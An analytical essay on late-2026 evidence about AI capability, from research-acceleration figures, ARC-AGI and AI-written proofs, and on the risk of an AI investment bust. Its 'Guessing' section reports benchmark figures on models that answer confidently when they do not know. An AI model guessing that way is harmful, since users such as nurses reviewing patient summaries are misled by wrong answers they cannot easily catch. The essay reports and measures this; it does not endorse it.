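AI companies now publish figures on their own research, where nobody designed the tasks as a test. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its AI agents completed, without help, 46 per cent of the two-to-four-hour tasks that researchers gave them, up from 23 per cent in March. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reported in September that people had intervened in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours.

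The success rate was 79 per cent for monitoring training runs and 25 per cent for writing the code that serves finished models to users. Monitoring is more fully specified, because the inputs are a stream of measurements, the signs of trouble are mostly familiar, and the output can be a short report. Serving code has to fit into a large system whose requirements are partly in the existing software and partly in colleagues' heads. Much of that code can be tested automatically, so how easily the work can be checked does not fully explain the gap, and lack of context probably matters as well.

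These figures count against the claim that AI has solved only specified tasks, because the agents often succeeded at work that somebody needed for its own sake. But researchers choose what to delegate. The figures would overstate the improvement since March if researchers have learned to delegate only suitable tasks, and understate it if they have begun to delegate more ambitious ones.

A 46 per cent success rate on tasks of two to four hours implies a horizon of roughly three hours, about a ninth of METR's highest figure. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, finds a much wider gap at 80 per cent success. He estimates that METR's method would have given the leading model a horizon of 26.7 hours in September. That is 133 times his central estimate for real work at OpenAI, which works out to about 12 minutes. He calculates that Google's internal figure is even shorter.

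Naam is right that real tasks are harder than test tasks of the same length, but the factor of 133 is probably too high. The 26.7 hours was projected from scores on a separate index of AI capabilities, not measured by METR. The longest 80 per cent horizon METR had reported by May was 3.1 hours, for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos. That is about 15 times Naam's figure for OpenAI. The human times are not comparable either. METR times people who are new to a problem, whereas a researcher at OpenAI already knows the project, so the same work takes less time and counts as a shorter task. Some tasks that researchers delegate may also be impossible for anyone, an objection that Naam discusses.

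Evidence from Anthropic points the other way. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the study that led the AI Futures Project to bring its forecasts forward, and it found that progress at the company had become about twice as fast. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out what this implies about the researchers:

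1. Capability depends on computing power and on algorithms. If computing power grows no faster than before, algorithms must improve roughly two to three times as fast to double the overall pace.
2. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, discovery speeds up only with the square root of labour. Labour must therefore increase by the square of two or three, which is four to nine times.
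3. Ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so keeping up the faster pace takes still more labour. Her rough estimate is ten times.

Anthropic's staff informally put their own speed-up at about 12 times.

A tenfold speed-up would be strong evidence against the narrow-task view. If AI did half of a researcher's work instantly and didn't affect the rest, the researcher would be only twice as fast. A tenfold speed-up leaves at most a tenth of the original hours, so AI would have to do almost every part of the job, including the parts that are hard to specify. But every step of Cotra's argument requires an assumption, and people tend to misjudge how much time a tool saves them. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. OpenAI's published figures suggest a smaller effect.

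### The ARC-AGI puzzles

Chollet built ARC to test how efficiently a system acquires new skills. Each puzzle in the first version, ARC-AGI-1 (2019), shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second and apply it to a new grid. Since every puzzle has its own rule, memorising answers should help little.

For five years the results supported Chollet. The best entry in a 2020 contest solved about 20 per cent of the puzzles, and in 2024 the language model GPT-4o solved about 5 per cent, although it had far more training than its predecessors. Then in December 2024 a preview of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7 per cent, and 87.5 per cent with 172 times as much computation. Chollet accepted that o3, unlike earlier language models, could adapt to unfamiliar tasks. His claim about efficiency still held, because o3 needed so much more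 computation to gain the last 12 points.

ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, uses puzzles that combine several rules. At least two people had solved each puzzle, while o3 scored about 3 per cent. Eleven months later Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 84.6 per cent. This weakened Chollet's argument more than the first version's results had, because he had designed the second version with reasoning models in mind and they reached a high score in less than a fifth of the time. Some of the gain may come from practice on similar puzzles. The organisers noticed that a Gemini 3 model used the puzzles' colour code in its written reasoning without having been given it.

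The third version, released in March 2026, consists of small games without instructions. The player has to discover what the controls do and, unlike in earlier versions, what counts as winning. The scoring also includes Chollet's idea of efficiency. It divides the number of actions a person needed for each level by the number the AI used, and squares the result. If a person finishes a level in 10 actions and an AI finishes it in 100, the AI scores (10/100)², or 1 per cent, for that level.

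People could complete all the games, while the best models of early 2026 scored below 1 per cent at launch. Some of that weakness came from how testers ran the models. OpenAI later raised GPT-5.6's score by changing two settings, which let the model keep its earlier reasoning between moves and condense the record of a long game. Chollet deserves credit for naming each test before models took it. He originally claimed that deep learning produces skill without the ability to adapt. That claim has narrowed to one about how many attempts a model needs when nobody has told it the goal.

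### Mathematics

On 23 November 2026 Anthropic, and then OpenAI, released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (November 2026) describes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. The question had been open since the late 1970s. It concerns two quantities that one can calculate from a square table of numbers. For a table with a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row,

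determinant = ad − bc

permanent = ad + bc

A table with 20 rows gives about 2.4 quintillion products to add or subtract. The minus signs in the determinant allow a shortcut that takes only some thousands of steps. The proofs show that the permanent has no comparable shortcut, because the number of additions and multiplications it needs grows faster than any fixed power of the number of rows. Both companies supplied versions of the proofs that the proof checker Lean can verify. In *VP ≠ VNP*, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow (November 2026) called the result the year's most important in the field "for now".

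On the same day, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a new algorithm for the minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the least total length that connects every point in a network. The textbook method sorts the links by length, then repeatedly adds the shortest one that does not close a loop. Sorting a million links takes about 20 comparisons per link, and the number rises as the network grows. The new algorithm does a fixed amount of work per link, however large the network, and makes no random choices. Computer scientists had wanted such a method for decades. According to Aaronson, the three researchers wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", in this case GPT-6.2 Astra. The researchers verified, simplified and clarified the result.

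OpenAI's earlier release gives a better idea of how often this works. On 6 October the company posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026) reports that the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, so it solved or made progress on roughly 9 per cent. About 45 per cent of the papers came with code that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026). OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts over a sign error the day after posting them, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (October 2026).

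A sceptic can reply that mathematics is a specified task. The problem is the input, the proof is the output, and a checker tests whether the proof is valid. Developers can reward a model for every valid proof, much as they rewarded AlphaGo for every win.

This reply explains why AI improved so quickly at mathematics, but it does not diminish the results. A Go player picks one of at most 361 points, whereas a proof can use definitions that nobody has written down, and the checker doesn't show which ones will help. No training data contained a proof that VP ≠ VNP, either. The models may have found one by combining known techniques in a way that nobody had tried, but human mathematicians often work like that too. These proofs make it very hard to maintain Marcus's argument that deep networks fail once they go beyond their examples.

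The results in mathematics therefore support the break view. General-purpose models like GPT-6.2 Astra also weaken the claim that success at specified tasks leads nowhere, because they produce new mathematics, write software and control robots. Sceptics can still argue, more narrowly, that AI does best when a result is easy to check. This position fits METR's findings and leaves an important part of research to people. OpenAI's model did not choose its 4,000 problems. Lean can confirm that a proof is valid, but somebody must still check that the formal statement expresses the intended claim and decide whether the theorem was worth proving.

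### Guessing

When nothing checks a model's work, it matters a great deal whether the model recognises what it does not know. Artificial Analysis tests this with factual questions that a model may decline to answer. Its "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers as a share of all the questions the model did not answer correctly, including those it declined. The figures below come from its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) and *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026).

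| Model | Guesses when it does not know (%) |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 59 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4 |

Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 questions out of 100. The first guesses on 59 per cent of the remaining 40 and gives about 24 wrong answers, so 28 per cent of its answers are wrong. The second guesses on 4 per cent of them and gives fewer than two wrong answers, so under 3 per cent of its answers are wrong. A user can trust only the second model without checking its answers.

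A low rate is not enough by itself, since a model that refused every question would score zero. But the differences between models show that frequent guessing is not inherent in the technology. It also does not disappear as models get better at other things, since the model behind the spanning tree algorithm has the highest rate of the four. A proof checker would catch a bad guess in mathematics, and tests would catch many in software, but a doctor or nurse has to notice one in a summary of a patient's history.

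## Whether revenue and use make another collapse less likely

People who hold the cycle view can accept that AI can produce mathematical proofs, translate text and drive taxis, but they doubt that customers will pay enough, soon enough, to cover the cost of the data centres.

### The cycle view and three possible endings

*Framing the AI Moment, and What We Got Wrong* (Kedrosky, 2026) compares the AI boom with earlier booms in canals, railways, electrification and fibre-optic cable. Each time, investors overinvested in new infrastructure and lost a great deal, but what they built was often useful in the long run. Kedrosky thinks most bubbles grow out of government policy, technology, property or credit, and that this one is unusual in involving all four.

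The economist Carlota Perez gives a more hopeful account. In a passage that Stratechery quotes, she divides each great surge of technology into two periods of about three decades. In the first, the "installation period", the new technology disrupts the old economy. She says a financial crash usually follows, and the benefits spread widely only after it.

Senator proposes three ways for a boom to end:

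- **Disillusionment.** People expected too much, so investors leave, companies stop their pilot projects and researchers avoid the term "AI". Expert systems ended this way.
- **Realism.** The boom deflates slowly while people learn what the technology is good for, and it becomes one component of larger systems.
- **Explosion.** The technology meets or exceeds expectations and transforms the world, as the internet eventually did.

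Senator hopes for realism and considers it the most likely ending. But the endings can overlap, since the same boom can end differently for investors and users. Internet shares collapsed in 2000, while the internet went on to transform the world.

### Why use may spread slowly

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, gives a reason why AI's effects may be delayed. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed a great deal but took decades to do so. They separate four steps: researchers improve a method, developers build products with it, some people start using the products, and organisations change how they work. Methods can improve very quickly without making organisations change any faster.

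Electric motors are the standard example. At first, factory owners put one large motor where the steam engine had been and gained little. They gained much more when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building to suit the flow of work. That took about forty years because owners had to replace buildings, retrain workers and learn which layouts worked.

Narayanan and Kapoor do not predict a crash, but their argument explains how the cycle of boom and bust could repeat. If companies need 20 years to reorganise around AI and lenders want their money back in 10, borrowers can default even though the technology works.

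One reply is that people have taken up AI much faster than they took up electricity. OpenAI reported 800 million weekly users of ChatGPT in October 2025, less than three years after its release, and Senator cites a finding that 78 per cent of organisations use AI for at least one function. Narayanan and Kapoor had already objected to such figures, because someone who asks one question a week counts as a user. They cite a survey in which 40 per cent of American adults had used generative AI in 2024, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours.

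Another reply is that AI may not need a new kind of factory, because a model that can read a company's files and use its existing software fits in more like a new employee. In *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), Scott Alexander and the AI Futures Project also argued that AI could speed up AI research long before other industries had adapted. METR's October study of Anthropic supports this second claim. But faster research inside one company does not repay the loans behind its data centres, and OpenAI's agents still did worst on work that depended on a large existing system. The continuing demand for radiologists also fits Narayanan and Kapoor's account better.

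### The two booms in numbers

| | Expert systems in the 1980s | The present boom |
|---|---|---|
| Investment in one year | About $1 billion (1985) | Over $252 billion (2024) |
| Main sources of money | Governments and large industrial companies | Technology companies, investors and lenders |
| Special hardware | Lisp workstations, made in small numbers | Chips from Nvidia and others, in very large numbers |
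| Main buyers of that hardware | Research laboratories | Owners of large data centres |
| Typical product | An empty shell that the customer had to fill with rules | A trained model, ready to use |

Prices have roughly tripled since 1985, so the larger of Senator's two investment figures is about 85 times the smaller after adjusting for inflation. The larger figure also includes money spent buying existing companies rather than building anything.

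Better products do not always pay off either. Senator cites a much-quoted estimate from an MIT project that 95 per cent of companies' generative AI pilots are failing. The project relied heavily on interviews. It also looked for measurable effects on profit, so a pilot that saved staff some time could count as a failure.

Spending has grown sharply since 2024. According to Global Rift's *The AI Boom Has a Payback Problem, Not a Demand Problem* (2026), four technology companies plan to spend more than $740 billion in 2026 on data centres and similar assets. Huxiu (虎嗅网) puts the four largest companies' capital spending at 2.44 per cent of American output, which is about the same amount.

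If the assets bought with the $740 billion spent in 2026 last five years on average, they cost $148 billion a year, before electricity, staff and interest. If the combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI grew as fast in 2026 as it did in 2025, it would reach about $144 billion a year. The comparison is rough, since the data centres also serve other customers and improve their owners' own products, such as advertising. But it shows why even very fast revenue growth does not rule out another collapse.

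### Debt and circular financing

The big technology companies used to pay for most of their data centres from profits, but they now borrow heavily as well. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports that the Bank of England expects their AI-related bonds to exceed $305 billion in 2026. That would be more than double the previous year's total and about 8 per cent of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings.

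Bonds are only part of what these companies owe. *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the Bank puts the total exposure of six companies at just over $4 trillion, including their existing debt, leases, guarantees and promises to buy equipment. The companies will meet most of these obligations if business goes well, so the total is not a forecast of losses.

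Some of the revenue also comes from money the seller invested in the buyer. If a chip maker invests $10 billion in an AI laboratory, which spends it all on the chip maker's products, the chip maker reports $10 billion in sales, although no outside customer has paid anything yet. Such deals are reasonable if outside customers come later. If they don't, the chip maker loses both its investment and a buyer. In the late 1990s, equipment makers such as Lucent lent telephone start-ups the money to buy their equipment, and lost heavily when the start-ups failed.

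凤凰网's *AI会重蹈互联网泡沫覆辙吗？* (2026) reports that the International Monetary Fund counted 14 circular deals in October. Nearly $1 trillion in shares and debt supported about $1.4 trillion in promised future revenue. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) calls AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warns that trouble in one area is increasingly likely to spread to others. It also says that AI investment has supported global growth and that the autumn's market swings had done limited damage elsewhere.

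凤凰网 is more optimistic than the Bank, because Microsoft, Google and Amazon have profitable older businesses and can postpone projects if AI disappoints. That protects those three companies, but not their suppliers. If Microsoft postpones a data centre, for example, Nvidia loses a sale. The biggest companies could therefore start a bust by postponing projects, and still survive it themselves.

### The autumn of 2026

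AI shares fell sharply in the autumn. Nvidia's shares lost 47.5 per cent of their value, more than $2.5 trillion, between 6 October and 20 November (Bomey, 2026, *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff*). On 5 November the main index of American chip shares fell 12.25 per cent, its worst day since March 2020 (Rastogi, 2026, *Dead Load*).

Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion when it sold shares to the public, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. The shares were offered at $83, reached $115.10 on the first day of trading, 19 November, and ended the next day at $88.91. Global Rift reports that the company had a net loss of $104 billion over nine months. Net losses before a listing can include large accounting charges, so this figure does not show how much cash the company used. *The AI Boom Is Impressive. Can It Last?*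 (Lorica, 2026) says the company's filing shows explosive revenue growth, growing commitments to buy computing power and dependence on customers who write software.

By 1 December the market had recovered part of the loss. Nvidia was about 34 per cent below its record, and the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, was 5.3 per cent below its own (The Korea Times, *Nvidia, other AI stocks rise and help Wall Street recover*, 2026). The next day, *USA Inc. could become Nvidia's next big shareholder* (Primack, 2026) raised the possibility of a government stake in Nvidia. Such a rescue might limit losses, but it would also make the industry depend more on a single sponsor, as AI did in the 1980s.

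### Three busts in four, and 143 per cent

The best available estimate of the odds of a bust comes from William Gildea's study of nearly 800 technologies over three centuries. *What 300 years of tech booms tell us about AI* (Warren and Gildea, 2026) reports that about 200 of them had booms that needed a physical buildout, and three in four of these booms ended in a bust. In the busts, share prices fell by a median of 58 per cent within three years of their peak. The present boom shares two features with past booms that ended in a bust. Investors can buy shares in companies that work only on AI, and outside money, much of it debt, pays for the construction.

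In past busts, companies built before they had paying customers. AI infrastructure already brings in revenue, which Warren and Gildea estimate at 143 per cent of the yearly cost of the data centres in service.

Suppose that at the same stage revenue covered costs in one out of five busts and in three out of five booms that ended well. These proportions are invented, but they show how much the third feature could matter. Revenue would cover costs a third as often in busts as in other booms, so the odds of a bust would fall from 3 to 1 to 1 to 1, a 50 per cent chance. The two features that AI shares with past busts would raise that chance again.

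The 143 per cent figure also leaves out data centres still under construction. Warren and Gildea calculate that revenue must grow by 64 per cent a year to cover the ones committed for the next two years. If today's yearly cost is 100, revenue is 143, and two years of such growth would raise it to 143 × 1.64² = 385. If that is just enough to break even, yearly costs will also be about 385.

| Revenue growth per year (%) | Revenue after two years | Share of costs covered (%) |
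|---|---|---|
| 0 | 143 | 37 |
| 30 | 242 | 63 |
| 50 | 322 | 84 |
| 64 | 385 | 100 |
| 100 | 572 | 149 |

Even revenue growth of 50 per cent a year, which would be very high in most industries, would leave a sixth of the costs uncovered. Buyers can still cancel some chip orders, which would reduce these costs but also chip makers' sales.

Another problem with the estimate is that data centres earn much of their AI revenue from laboratories, which pay partly with investors' money. The 143 per cent figure therefore does not prove that final customers cover the cost. It is better evidence that demand is strong now than that demand would survive a shortage of capital.

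### The internet after 2000

American spending on telecommunications equipment rose from about $62 billion in 1996 to $135 billion in 2000, then fell for several quarters in a row, according to 凤凰网. Share prices moved much more. An index of 400 internet companies rose tenfold between the end of 1997 and March 2000, then lost 80 per cent in nine months, according to *Introduction for Bubbles and Crashes*, from a book by Brent Goldfarb and David Kirsch. After inflation, the technology-heavy NASDAQ index did not regain its earlier value until January 2018.

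Internet use kept growing through the dot-com crash. In the Pew Research Center's surveys, the share of American adults online rose from about half in 2000 to about two-thirds in 2005. Amazon's shares lost more than 90 per cent of their value between late 1999 and the autumn of 2001, but its sales rose from $2.8 billion in 2000 to $3.9 billion in 2002.

Use can grow while investors lose money. Suppose a data centre costs $100 million a year, of which $70 million repays the loans used to build it and $30 million pays for power and staff. If revenue falls to $60 million, the owner defaults. A new owner who buys the site cheaply, without the old loans, makes $30 million a year by keeping it open. The lenders have lost money, but the only change customers notice may be lower prices.

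The AI boom will probably leave behind less useful equipment than the internet boom did. Fibre-optic cable from 1999 was still useful a decade later, whereas a chip from 2026 may be badly outdated by 2031. The buildings and power connections will last longer, and trained models can be copied at almost no cost. After a crash, companies would still have cheap access to the AI of 2026, but they would have to raise new money to build anything much larger.

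### Would research and use shrink as they did after 1987?

After the 1980s boom, the field lost people as well as money. 虎嗅网 reports that attendance at the main American AI conference fell 74 per cent, from 5,334 in 1986 to 1,379 in 1993. Symbolics filed for bankruptcy protection in 1993, and its assets later sold for about $535,000.

Nothing comparable has happened in this boom so far. Private investment in AI fell 28 per cent between 2021 and 2023, when interest rates rose and technology shares dropped, but by 2025 it was 2.4 times its 2021 level. Money mostly moved from one kind of AI to another. In the database of Huxiu (虎嗅网), funding for business automation fell 86 per cent from its 2021 peak, and computer vision funding fell 67 per cent after 2020, while funding for companies developing leading models rose from about $1.1 billion in 2022 to $18 billion in 2023. Driverless car companies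 lost most of their funding after 2021, but by 2026 they had more than before.

Investors who gave up on computer vision could turn to language models, which looked like a different business. That protected the field, but it may not do so next time. One kind of model now supports coding tools, customer service, translation and some robots, and AI receives 82.7 per cent of American venture capital, up from 35.3 per cent in 2021. Because these uses share a method, technical progress in one carries over to the others, and a loss of confidence would too.

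Research has concentrated in the same way. Senator counted one paper with large language models in its title at that conference in 2022 and 264 in 2025. At the 1982 conference, nine titles mentioned experts or expert systems. A fall in funding would probably hit the largest training runs first, because they cost the most and earn nothing until they succeed. Work on better algorithms needs less money, although it still needs large computers for experiments.

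Everyday use looks safer. Many companies had good reason to stop using expert systems, which were expensive to maintain. A company that uses AI to write software can keep doing so as long as the result is worth more than the running cost, and models whose weights are public will still be available if their developers close. The Irish Times' *Are we ready for the AI bubble bursting?* (2026) argues that the longer the investment surge goes on, the more damage a crash will do. That is a good reason to expect a later crash to hurt lenders and suppliers more, but not to expect people to give up tools that save them time.

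Another large fall in AI shares is therefore quite likely, and a slowdown in the most expensive research would probably follow. A decline in use as large as that of the late 1980s is much less likely.

### What a crash would show about the technology

On 20 November 2026, the day Anthropic's mathematician announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, Nvidia's shares fell 14 per cent and Anthropic's fell 8.5 per cent. The shares fell for reasons other than the proof, and Bomey lists several, including a scandal over Nvidia's chief executive, an investigation of its accounts, possible limits on chip exports and votes against new data centres.

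Interest rates alone can move share prices a long way. A profit of $100 due in 20 years is worth $100 / 1.05^20 = $37.69 today at an interest rate of 5 per cent, and $31.18 at 6 per cent. The extra percentage point cuts its value by 17 per cent without any change in the technology. Competition can also lower share prices. If several companies offer equally good models, what they charge may fall so far that users get nearly all the benefit and shareholders get little.

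A crash would be evidence against the technical claims only if its cause were technical. A crash that began with a default on a data-centre loan, for example, would not count against them. If customers cancelled because models kept failing at work that nobody had specified in advance, that would support the narrow-task view. If larger training runs stopped producing better models, that would weaken the claim that performance rises predictably with computing power.

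The same caution applies to rising prices. Nvidia's shares nearly halved between their record on 6 October and 20 November, though AI had not become less capable in that time.
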